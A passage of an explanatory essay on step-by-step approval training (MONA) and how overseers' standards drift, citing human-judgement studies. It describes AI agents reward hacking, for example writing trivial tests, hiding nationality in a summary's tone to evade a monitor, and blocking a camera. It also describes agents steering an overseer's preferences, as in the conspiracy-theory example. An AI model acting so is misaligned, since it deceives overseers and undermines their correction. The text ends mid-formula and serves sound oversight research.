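# Human overseers who change over time, and how step-by-step approval training can shift their standards

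## Step-by-step approval and the overseer who changes

Step-by-step approval is a way of training an AI agent in which an overseer scores each action and the agent learns from every score separately. For example, a rater at a software company might judge a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and reads the output. The rater sees the task, the work so far and one proposed step, such as a new helper function or a changed test, and scores how much the step will help. Training then makes highly scored steps more likely. By the end of the project, the same rater has scored about twelve thousand steps, nearly all from successive versions of one agent.

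By then she judges the agent's work differently. She knows which of its shortcuts cause trouble later. She has stopped opening the files that it nearly always gets right. In the first week she marked down long explanatory comments, but now they look normal to her, and a step without them looks bare. Some of these changes improve her judgement and others damage it, but nobody could tell which from a log of her scores.

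The case is invented, but some evidence supports the pattern. In the *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) experiments, people scored an agent live while it learned. In tasks with longer horizons, they gave similar behaviour different scores at different times. One explanation is that raters first reward an agent for trying and later expect it to reach the goal. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also starts from the premise that one person's criteria may shift with experience, new contexts and changed goals.

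Changes in the overseer matter more for step-by-step approval than for most training methods, because the argument that step-by-step approval is safe depends on what the agent can gain from later rewards. That argument is simplest when the overseer stays the same from the first step to the last.

### Ordinary and myopic optimization

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its learned rule for choosing actions, toward actions that brought high reward. A step is one action with its own reward, and an episode is the sequence of steps that makes up one task.

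In ordinary reinforcement learning an action also gets credit for what comes after it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give the target in a form equivalent to this one:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_i$ the state at step $i$, $r$ the reward, $T$ the last step, and $\gamma$ a discount between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Long plans arise because the learner maximizes the whole sum. If a dull change at step 3 makes steps 4 to 20 score better, the learner credits step 3 with the gain, whether or not anyone understood the connection. Step 3 would get credit in the same way if it raised those scores by making the rater more lenient.

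Myopic optimization deletes the sum, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to zero:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\, r(s_i,a)$$

Training now reinforces each action only by its own immediate reward. Alone, this makes a poor programmer, since much good work on a large program looks pointless at the moment of doing it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore put the foresight into the reward. Their overseer judges now how useful an action will be later, without waiting for the outcome, and this judgement is what they call non-myopic approval. With $r^I$ for the ordinary instantaneous reward and $r^A$ for the approval, the full objective is

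$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\big(r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\big)$$

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In a blog post also called *MONA*, the paper's short title, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah contrast foresight that comes from the optimizer with foresight that comes from the reward. An optimizer can find plans that no human understands. Under MONA, the agent learns only long-range strategies that made sense to someone, because an overseer can only approve of steps whose point she can see.

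MONA targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward for behaviour that the designer would reject if they understood it. Some reward hacks need only one action, such as a chatbot's flattering reply, and MONA does not address these. Others need at least two steps that work together, such as disabling a check and then exploiting its absence. MONA addresses these multi-step hacks, provided that approval does not depend on the action's actual outcome. In one experiment where it did, the hacking came back. MONA can also keep an agent from learning good actions. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it.

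Farquhar and colleagues prove two results in an appendix about how well a MONA agent can perform. If the approval equals the future reward expected under the best possible policy, the agent is optimal. If it equals the future reward expected under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both proofs assume that approval is a fixed function of state and action, which is not true of a rater whose scores change over the months.

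### Theorem 3.1 and the experiments

Farquhar and colleagues make the safety argument precise with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities it affects. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could get more reward by setting that quantity directly. This incentive exists exactly when the diagram has a path of arrows from the agent's action, through the quantity, to a reward that counts for that action.

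According to Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper, an ordinary agent has a control incentive at each step over the current and all later states and rewards in the episode. A MONA agent has a control incentive over the current state and the current reward, which includes approval, but not over any later state or reward. The proof is that later rewards don't count toward the choice of the current action, so no path through a later state leads to a reward that the agent is optimizing.

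A MONA agent is still rewarded for current approval, so it still gains by making a step look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that leads a human rater to think an action will turn out well. They also stress that removing an incentive does not guarantee how the agent will behave. It might still carry out a harmful sequence because each step happens to look best when the agent takes it, or because it has acquired goals that differ from its reward.

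Their experiments compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training led to correct but trivial tests, a high measured reward and poor results on held-out tests, while MONA led to a lower measured reward but better code. In the second, the model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from the summary alone. In the data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time, but a monitor penalised mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries and scored almost perfectly, while the MONA agent scored about 70 per cent, the most possible without using nationality. In the third, a small grid world, an agent was supposed to push one block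 into a hole in view of a camera. Agents with a long horizon blocked the camera and pushed in two blocks, but the myopic agent did not.

No person scored anything in these runs. A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the tests against a written rubric, giving one point to a test that was valid and correct, 0.3 to a test that was only one of these, and zero otherwise. A program ran the code against the tests and counted the passes. Another fixed copy of Gemini rated each loan summary from 0 to 10 for allusions to nationality, and the synthetic data determined whether the loan decision was right. In the grid world, approval was calculated as the expected later reward under a well-behaved policy, with random noise added in some runs. The same grader, with the same prompt, scored the first and last test suites of the training run. This design is sensible for studying the agent, but it doesn't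 show what happens when the grader changes too. The added noise doesn't show this either, because random error doesn't respond to what the agent did earlier.

Human overseers are nonetheless among MONA's intended users. Farquhar and colleagues list human scores and preferences as possible sources of approval, alongside hand-written rules and AI judges. In the discussion under their blog post, one commenter sketches a version for long chains of reasoning, in which AI debaters point out flaws in two possible next steps, a human picks the better one, and the human stays in the loop while the agent improves. Another reply notes that the overseer sees the history of the run, which helps her avoid repeating a mistake. She therefore also reads each step in light of the steps before it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists MONA among the remedies for deception by AI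 agents.

### An overseer with a state

A model of the overseer's side already exists. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function. Their dynamic-reward version adds a variable for the person who does the evaluating:

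$$M=\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ \mathcal{T},\ R_\theta\rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states of the world, $A$ the set of actions and $\Theta$ the set of states that the person can be in. Each personal state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same step may earn 0.9 from a rater in one state and 0.4 from the same rater in another. The transition rule moves the world and the person together:

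$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

The current state of the world, the current state of the person and the agent's action together determine the probabilities of the next states of the world and the person. The agent's action $a_t$ can therefore affect $\theta_{t+1}$, the next state of the person who judges its work.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whose AI system can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories. At first, Bob scores being left alone at 10 and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. One exposure makes him a believer, and he scores every later exposure at 100. If the agent adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, showing him conspiracy theories earns 0 over two steps, while leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. An agent that maximizes this total over three or more steps will therefore convert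 Bob, although he would have objected beforehand. A myopic agent, which optimizes one step at a time, leaves him alone if he isn't yet a believer. If he already is, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories, because it optimizes for the overseer's current standards.

In Carroll and colleagues' model, the variable $\theta$ includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else inside the person that affects an evaluation. They grant that this can sound odd, since someone who has just eaten breakfast and declines another has not acquired new values, and neither has someone who revises an opinion after learning a fact. But existing methods for learning rewards from human feedback do not separate such things, so the model uses whatever those methods return.

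The broad reading is the useful one for an overseer, because training acts on the score regardless of what produced it. The overseer state is everything in the overseer that affects a judgement and can change between judgements, such as standards, trust in the agent, knowledge and attention. A standard is the level or kind of output at which the overseer starts to approve. Drift is a lasting change in that standard over many judgements, whatever its cause. The term is neutral and covers both a rater who becomes stricter after learning that a software library is unsafe and one who has got used to sloppy tests. A rater who approves carelessly late in the afternoon but is back to normal the next morning has changed state without drifting.

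If someone's criteria change in this way after a certain date, a model trained on their earlier answers should predict their later answers less accurately as time passes. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) tests this by measuring the prediction error over successive batches of ten questions. The error grew for some participants.

### Influence, and the problem of doing nothing

A rater would change somewhat over six months with any agent, or with none. To say that this agent changed her, one has to know how she would have changed anyway. Carroll and colleagues take as their baseline an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system does nothing at every step. The person's states then follow a course of their own, which they call the natural reward evolution. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if

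$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)\neq\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

where $\xi^\theta=(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1})$ is the sequence of the person's states over $H$ steps. Applied to an overseer, influence is the part of a change that would not have happened without the agent's outputs.

Since the definition compares probabilities, the history of a single rater cannot establish influence. Establishing it requires comparable raters, some with the agent and some without it, or strong assumptions in place of that comparison. The definition also doesn't depend on intention or benefit, so accidental side effects and good teaching count as influence just as successful manipulation does.

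An inaction baseline is awkward here because a rater judges what the agent does, and an agent that does nothing gives her nothing to judge. Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction is hard to define in practice. For a recommender system that chooses between news and clickbait, they treat news as the inactive choice and call that decision somewhat arbitrary.

A workable equivalent for the coding case is a reference agent, such as the version from before training began. The same kind of rater works the same hours on its outputs. Effects of the work itself, such as boredom, then appear on both sides of the comparison and largely cancel. The remaining effect comes from differences between the trained agent's outputs and the reference agent's. If the baseline were human-written code, the estimate would also include the effect of getting used to machine-written code in general. Either baseline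 is defensible, but a claim of influence means little unless its baseline is stated.

### Where a change comes from and where it lives

Suppose the rater approved 60 per cent of steps in January and 75 per cent in June. If she rescores the January steps in June and approves 75 per cent of those too, her standard has loosened. The agent's outputs may be responsible, since thin tests look ordinary to someone who has seen thousands of them. If raters who worked with the reference agent did not loosen in this way, the agent influenced her standard.

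Other things can also change a rater's scores over half a year. She moves to an evening shift and is often tired, and the company tells her in a memo to stop marking down style. These things would have happened with the reference agent too, so they are not influence, but they still affect training. Each update depends on the score, not on what caused it, so an agent can end up with June's habits because of the memo.

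Some causes are partly external and partly the agent's influence. If the agent's steps grow longer during training, each one takes more effort to read and the rater tires sooner. The extra tiredness is the agent's influence, because an agent that wrote shorter steps would not have caused it. The comparison with a baseline identifies this influence, but sorting causes by type would miss it because all fatigue would count as an outside cause.

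A change in standards can also persist in a rating team's written guidelines, worked examples and training for newcomers. For example, senior raters who have long been used to thin tests might add a line to the guidelines that makes tests optional for small helper functions. A newcomer who has never seen the agent's work would then adopt this standard. Her own standard for the job would not have drifted, since she had none before, but the team's would have. Whether the team's change counts as influence depends on its cause, just as it does for one person. The agent indirectly influenced the newcomer if the senior raters added the line because the agent had worn them down, but not if the legal department introduced it for its own reasons.

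Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model extends to groups, with the changing reward function representing the group's combined preferences. For a rating team, $\theta$ would include the guideline document and the training examples as well as the raters' states of mind, so a company could replace every rater and still keep part of the old $\theta$.

### Software judges that change

Even a language model with fixed weights, which seems to be the ideal stateless overseer, has a state if it is given a memory. If the model stores every case it judges, together with the score, and looks up similar cases before judging a new one, its scores can change even though its weights don't. A step that would score 0.5 with an empty memory might score 0.8 once the model has stored four hundred similar steps that it approved. The memory is part of the overseer state because it affects judgements and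 changes between them. Since the agent's outputs fill the memory, and a different agent would have filled it differently, this meets the full definition of influence without involving psychology.

The mathematics allows the memory to be treated either as part of the judge $\theta$ or, since it is a file on a disk, as part of the world $s$. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who uses their model must choose where the person's state ends and the outside world begins. They also prove that, once the agent's objective is fixed, an ordinary decision process with the full history in its state can represent the same problem. Keeping the memory in $\theta$ is useful in practice because it makes it natural to ask how the judge with January's memory would score a step from June, and checking for drift requires answering a question like this.

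The other hard case is a fixed model without a memory whose prompt an engineer edits on the first of each month. Only the prompt can change, so it belongs to $\theta$. An edit that corrects a spelling mistake and changes no scores produces a new state with the same standard. An edit that adds an instruction to accept partial fixes changes the standard. That change is drift if it stays in place through the judgements that follow, even though it happened all at once.

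Whether that edit counts as influence depends on why the engineer made it. If the company changed its coding rules, she would have made the same edit with any agent. If she spent the last week of the month reading the agent's transcripts and came to find partial fixes acceptable, then the agent's outputs influenced the prompt through her. The old prompt, the new prompt and every score could be identical in both cases. Calling a judge "a fixed model" therefore settles little unless we also know what happens to its instructions and memory. In the strict sense, a frozen approval model is one whose weights, instructions and memory all stay constant during training.

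### The overseer in the diagram

The causal diagram behind Theorem 3.1 has states, actions and rewards, but no separate node for the overseer's state. One can add a node for the overseer's state at the next step, with an arrow into it from the agent's present action and an arrow from it to the next approval. Ordinary training counts the next approval toward the present action, so a path runs from the action through the overseer to a reward, and the agent has a control incentive over the overseer's future state. MONA does not count the next approval toward the present action, so this incentive disappears. The theorem's reasoning therefore carries over to an overseer who changes, at least for the training objective as written. However, Carroll and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that myopia may only hide an incentive to influence people, which details of the training set-up can then reveal.

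The agent's actions can still affect the rater. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose only objective is to act as randomly as possible. The objective has nothing to do with people, but in some environments random actions will push people's preferences off their natural course, so an agent that succeeds at the task will also change those preferences. They deliberately call this an incentive for influence, using the term more broadly than in Theorem 3.1, because they doubt that accidental effects on people are always harmless. A coding agent trained with step-by-step approval is a less artificial example. Training favours steps that the rater approves of at the time, and she carries whatever those steps have taught her, or got her used to, into her next judgement. The agent may therefore still steer the future overseer, even though Theorem 3.1 removes a reason to do so.

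## Evidence that human judges change over many judgements

An agent can steer its future overseer only if overseers change in response to what they judge. Studies of people who make long runs of similar judgements point to three processes. In habituation, a judge responds less strongly to something that keeps recurring. In anchoring, she judges each item against earlier items or scores, so her reference point shifts as those change. In learning, her knowledge changes, including her knowledge of her own criteria. These processes can push a standard in opposite directions, and in ordinary work they happen together.

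### Habituation to routine approvals

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how people approve single actions. Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, asked the user for permission before each action under its earlier default settings. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

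Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, blocked the command. Testers were more lenient later in a session. About 17 per cent blocked the command early on, compared with about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked dangerous commands at a steady rate however long the session ran.

About five testers in six approved the dangerous command even early in the session, so habituation during the session cannot explain most of the failures. Some testers may have already picked up the habit of approving from other software. Others may have assumed that nothing could go badly wrong in a vendor's test environment.

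The fall comes from comparing different people, since each tester met only one dangerous command. Testers who got through fifty prompts may have been faster or less careful from the start. The company also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was arguing for replacing manual approval with its own automatic check. The testers' approvals were not used to train a model, and the prompts interrupted their coding task, whereas scoring steps is a rater's whole job. A rater might therefore habituate more slowly, although she sees far more than fifty items.

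Ordinary use of Claude Code shows a similar pattern. Users approve 97 per cent of single permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. The 97 per cent alone is weak evidence of habituation, since most commands are probably harmless. The contrast with plans is more informative, because general indifference is unlikely to explain it. Plans are infrequent and contain choices that the user cares about, while permission prompts can appear hundreds of times a day. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had also built leniency into their settings by writing a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

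Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude Code run with no manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise, from 5 per cent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which newcomers check every action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Its data on why people interrupt partly support that interpretation. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17 per cent were complaints that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

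The growing trust may also be justified. Among the company's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Manual approval was the default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people taking time to change their settings. Some may also come from selection, since people who were unhappy with the agent probably never reached 750 sessions. The figures show that more actions go through unexamined as experience grows, but not whether this is due to habituation or justified trust.

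Fatigue lifts with rest, so it is a change in the overseer's state rather than drift in her standard. It is easy to confuse with habituation, but it need not make a judge lenient. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, summarise two studies of radiologists. In a workshop where 197 radiologists read mammograms, specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly called healthy) fell from 82.74 per cent in the early morning to 71.70 per cent in the late morning. The later readings therefore contained more false alarms, and a rater who changed in the same way would reject more good steps. The other study compared 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists with the final versions that senior staff had reviewed. The similarity between the two generally declined over the working day and recovered somewhat around midday, with a weaker recovery toward the end of the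 week.

### Categories that widen when examples become rare

In habituation, people stop noticing something common. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, studied how people apply a category when its members become rare. In their first experiment, 21 Harvard students each saw 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, for half a second each and decided whether each one was blue. During the first 200 trials, half the dots came from the blue half of the range. This share stayed the same for one group, while for the other it fell in stages to 6 per cent by trial 351 and stayed there.

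By the last 200 trials, students in the second group were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. In the group with a constant mix, the judgements at the end matched those at the start almost exactly, so a thousand repetitions did not by themselves change how students judged the dots.

Levari and colleagues then tried to get rid of the effect. They told participants in advance that blue dots would become less common, but the category still widened. Asking another group to answer consistently throughout did not help. A third group got the same request and was offered a bonus of 10 dollars for the five most consistent people, which weakened the effect but did not remove it. The category also widened when blue dots became less common abruptly rather than gradually. When blue dots became more common, the category narrowed.

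The same thing happened with judgements closer to those of an overseer. In one experiment, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a natural remedy for itching. For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent, and these students began to reject more of the ambiguous ones. In another experiment, 48 students judged computer-generated faces, and when threatening faces became rarer, students began to judge more of the ambiguous faces as threatening.

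A rater of coding steps will probably see flawed steps become rare, because early versions of the agent make many mistakes and later versions make few. If her idea of a "flawed step" widens as the students' categories did, she will mark down borderline steps in June that she would have passed in January.

The testers changed in the opposite direction, becoming more lenient as they went through the prompts. A difference between the tasks probably explains this. The students looked at every item, and their answers changed only on the borderline cases. The testers missed a command that was not borderline, most likely because they had stopped reading. Both changes could happen in one rater, who might become harsher on the steps she reads and miss more faults in those she skims.

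### Feedback and the direction of the shift

Long before the dot experiments, research on visual search found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a simulated airport baggage check, searchers missed a far larger share of guns and knives when these appeared in 2 per cent of bags than when they appeared in half. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, asked why rarity narrows a category in visual search but widens it in the dot experiments.

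Their analysis uses signal detection theory, which separates a judge's ability from her standard. Let $H$ be the share of real targets that she flags, $F$ the share of non-targets that she flags by mistake, and $z$ the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H)+z(F)\big)$$

The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well a rater can tell targets, such as flawed steps, from non-targets. The criterion $c$ measures how much evidence she needs before she flags something. Suppose a rater flags 84 per cent of flawed steps and 16 per cent of sound ones, and six months later flags 69 per cent and 7 per cent. Her $d'$ is about 2 both times, so she can still tell flawed steps from sound ones about as well as before. But her $c$ has risen from 0 to about 0.5, which means she now needs more evidence to flag a step and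 lets more flaws pass.

In the first experiment, the analysis covered 51 people recruited online, who judged blue and purple dots in two rounds of 600 trials. In each round, the share of blue dots was 50 per cent for the first 200 trials and 10 per cent for the rest. In the round where participants learned after every answer whether it was right, they called fewer dots blue once blue became rare, but in the round without feedback they called more dots blue. Their sensitivity stayed about the same while their criterion for calling a dot blue moved in opposite directions in the two rounds, so their standard changed.

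Lyu and colleagues suggest that people kept track of different things in the two rounds. Without feedback, a person can notice only that she is saying "blue" less often, and she may compensate by saying it more. With feedback, she can also see that more of her mistakes are now false alarms, and she corrects for those.

The order of the rounds also mattered, and this is where anchoring is easiest to see. When the feedback stopped, people who had started with it kept the narrow category they had learned and used it as the reference point for new judgements. In a second experiment, in which 48 people sorted rounded shapes from bumpy ones, this carry-over was strong enough to cancel the widening that otherwise occurs without feedback.

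Step-by-step approval is more like the round without feedback, because the rater must judge each step before its outcome is known and so gets no immediate feedback on her decision. If the parallel holds, she should become stricter as flaws become rarer. The parallel isn't exact, because she reads the history of each run and will sometimes discover that a step she approved an hour ago broke something. Neither experiment included such late, irregular feedback.

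### Scores that follow the agent's progress

Unlike the dots, an agent in training learns from the answers, and people who train agents seem to score each agent against its own recent behaviour. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided the green ones. After each move, the worker set a slider between −50 (strong punishment) and 50 (strong reward).

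The dog's behaviour was in fact fixed in advance. In the first two episodes it behaved badly and cut through the green squares, or did an alright job by taking a detour, or took the best route. In the third episode every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the scores for the first step of that episode, which was the same step for everyone:

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean score for the same step | Median score |
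|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Most workers rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it when it was not. Scores for a dog that repeated its "alright" performance were not significantly different from scores for one that had got worse after a "good" performance, so the score did not simply fall as the earlier behaviour got better. Scoring against recent behaviour may also explain the shifting scores in the *Pref-GUIDE* experiments.

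The earlier episodes are one possible cause. Another is that, before training began, the researchers told the workers whether their dog was bad, alright or good at the task and showed them examples. It is also unclear whether the workers' idea of good walking changed, since they may have wanted the same route throughout and used the slider to mean "better than before" or "worse than before". This makes little difference for the agent, because the level at which approval began had moved either way. The comparison rests on one step in one short session, so it doesn't show whether the change would have lasted.

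MacGlashan and colleagues regard this way of scoring as sensible teaching, and they model it with a quantity called the advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total future reward expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total expected from following $\pi$ from $s$ onwards. The advantage measures how much better an action is than what the agent normally does. Suppose three possible edits to a program are worth 2, 5 and 8. While the agent normally makes the edit worth 2, a rater who scores by advantage gives the middle edit $5-2=3$. Once the agent normally makes the edit worth 8, she gives the middle edit $5-8=-3$. The best edit's score falls from 6 to 0, so the rater praises it less as the agent adopts it.

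A change of this kind need not mislead a myopic learner. At any one time, $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the same for all three edits, so subtracting it leaves their order unchanged and the best edit still scores highest. The change causes errors when a learner pools scores from different times as if they were on one scale, because an early 3 for the middle edit then beats a late 0 for the best one.

MacGlashan and colleagues show a related failure on a small wheeled robot trained with an older method, TAMER. TAMER predicts how much feedback each action will get and picks the action with the highest prediction, so it is myopic. They first taught the robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball, using many rewards in quick succession, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder alone. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. They then gave it one more reward for staying still,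 weaker than the earlier burst, and it drove forward. The weaker reward had lowered TAMER's estimate for staying still until driving forward looked better. A trainer whose praise fades because the agent is doing well could cause the same failure without any change in what she wants.

### Criteria that judges learn from the outputs

Judges also work out what they want by looking at outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine industry practitioners build automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence. The practitioners chose criteria, graded outputs as good or bad, and thought aloud for up to 40 minutes.

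Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they had not foreseen. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For instance, two of them had a rule that everything the model picked out should be a proper noun. At first they failed any output that broke the rule even once. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call such changes criteria drift.

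Learning can make judges stricter, when they add a criterion, or more lenient, when they relax one. But it isn't always clear that a change is learning. The two practitioners may have realised that their rule was needlessly harsh for a messy task, or they may have lowered their demands to what this model could deliver. Shankar and colleagues describe the participants as fitting their criteria to the model's behaviour, which is compatible with both explanations. The study was small and had no second group grading a better model's outputs. Such a group would have helped distinguish the explanations, because criteria that relax only for a weak model look more like demands lowered to suit it.

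It does show that a judge's initial criteria can have gaps she cannot detect before she starts judging. One participant had not considered whether the model could mention Nike when the tweet contained only the hashtag #Nike, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Holding a rater to her initial criteria would preserve such gaps.

One practitioner said twice that they had failed an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their previous grades. Their opinion had changed, but they anchored to their own record. Steady scores are therefore not proof that a judge's opinion has stayed the same.

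### Inconsistency in preference data

The data that companies and researchers use to train language models gives less clear evidence about timing. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines two collections of human preference scores, PRISM and PluriHarms. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human ratings supply the training reward. The paper counts a pair of scores as inconsistent if the same annotator scored two similar prompts 15 or more points apart. The typical annotator routinely produced such pairs, so they can't be attributed to a few careless people.

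This kind of inconsistency could come from an annotator whose scores vary randomly around a fixed standard or from one whose standard drifts steadily in one direction. Only the order of the judgements can distinguish the two. The *Moral Change or Noise?* experiments used that order and found that prediction errors grew for some participants but not others. Mou and colleagues also cite research on labelling abusive language in which people's judgements shifted between sessions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for such shifts.

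### Annotators who hardly change

Many judges stay steady, at least on easy tasks. Mou and colleagues looked for people whose reliability changes, to train systems that decide when to leave a case to a human expert. They used CIFAR-10H, a set of labels from 2,571 online workers who each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. Average accuracy was 94.9 per cent. The researchers compared each worker's first 100 photographs with their last 100.

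The accuracy of 18 workers, 0.7 per cent of the total, fell by more than 10 percentage points. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks. Chance probably explains few of these falls, since it would produce only one or two if every worker had average accuracy and nobody changed. Other workers stayed accurate on the same photographs, so harder photographs were not the cause.

The 18 did not all change in the same way. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Another dropped briefly to about 15 per cent accuracy in the middle of the session and then recovered completely. A few were close to guessing for most of the session, which suggests they were never really trying.

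Large declines within a session do occur in this task, but they are rare. This result applies only partly to someone rating coding steps. A person's standard for telling a cat from a truck can change very little, and a shift that affected only borderline items would barely change accuracy. The 10-point cut-off also excludes smaller declines, and 200 photographs make a short session. The students who saw a constant mix of dots provide better evidence of stability, because many of the dots were borderline and the students' judgements still remained stable over 1,000 trials.

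### Direction, speed and cause

The findings differ in which way the standard moved, how fast it moved, and whether the judged outputs were responsible.

| Finding | Direction | Speed | Did the judged outputs cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous command among routine prompts (Anthropic) | More lenient | Within a session | Unclear, since different people were compared |
| Automatic approval in Claude Code (Anthropic) | Fewer actions checked beforehand, more interruptions | Hundreds of sessions | Unclear; good performance may have earned trust |
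| Rare targets without feedback (Levari and colleagues) | Category widens; stricter if the targets are flaws | A few hundred judgements | Yes, the mix of items did |
| Rare targets with feedback (Lyu and colleagues) | Category narrows; more lenient if the targets are flaws | A few hundred judgements | Yes, together with the feedback |
| Training a virtual dog (MacGlashan and colleagues) | Stricter when the agent fails to improve | Two episodes | Probably, though trainers also knew the dog's level |
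| Grading model outputs (Shankar and colleagues) | Both | Under an hour | Probably, but there was no comparison group |
| Radiologists over a morning (Mou and colleagues) | More false alarms | Hours | Probably not; the time of day is the likelier cause |
| Sorting photographs (Mou and colleagues) | Less accurate, in 0.7 per cent of workers | Within 200 items | No sign of it |

The best evidence that outputs change a judge comes from experiments in which researchers controlled what people saw. These experiments were short. In the longest, each person made 1,200 judgements, compared with the coding rater's twelve thousand, and the researchers did not check months later whether the new standard had lasted. The evidence over longer periods comes from product use and hospital records, where experience, trust, tiredness and the quality of the work all change together. Lasting drift caused by an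 agent's outputs is therefore a reasonable extrapolation from the experiments, not a direct finding.

Opposite changes can also cancel out in a rater's overall approval rate. Suppose that in one month, widening categories make her reject an extra 5 per cent of the steps, all borderline ones that she read closely, while habituation makes her approve an equal number of bad steps that she only skimmed and would otherwise have rejected. Her approval rate stays the same, although the agent is now learning from different judgements.

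## How standards can drift when nothing rewards the drift

In the experiments on dots and virtual dogs, researchers chose what people saw. In step-by-step approval, what a rater sees next depends partly on what she has approved so far, because training makes highly scored steps more common. The argument that this can carry her standard a long way has three premises:

- How much a rater approves of an output depends on her state.
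- Her state responds to the outputs she has already judged.
- Training moves the agent's policy towards whatever she approves of now.

If all three premises hold, each approval changes the policy's next outputs, and those outputs change the overseer's next approval, so the policy and the overseer can drift together. None of the premises involves a reward for changing the overseer, so Theorem 3.1 doesn't rule this out. But each premise fails under some conditions.

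### Approval depends on the rater's state

A rater's mood and habits affect her scores, but this may not matter once a company combines the scores of many raters. Suppose 100 raters each stray by about 0.1 from the score they would give in their normal state, independently and in no particular direction. Their average strays by only about 0.01, and more raters would shrink the error further.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* sets out when this reasoning works. In RLHF, raters often compare two responses instead of scoring one. With $\theta$ for the rater's state, the preference that reaches training is an average over states:

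$$\bar p(y\succ y'\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y\mid\theta)-r(x,y'\mid\theta)\big)\big]$$

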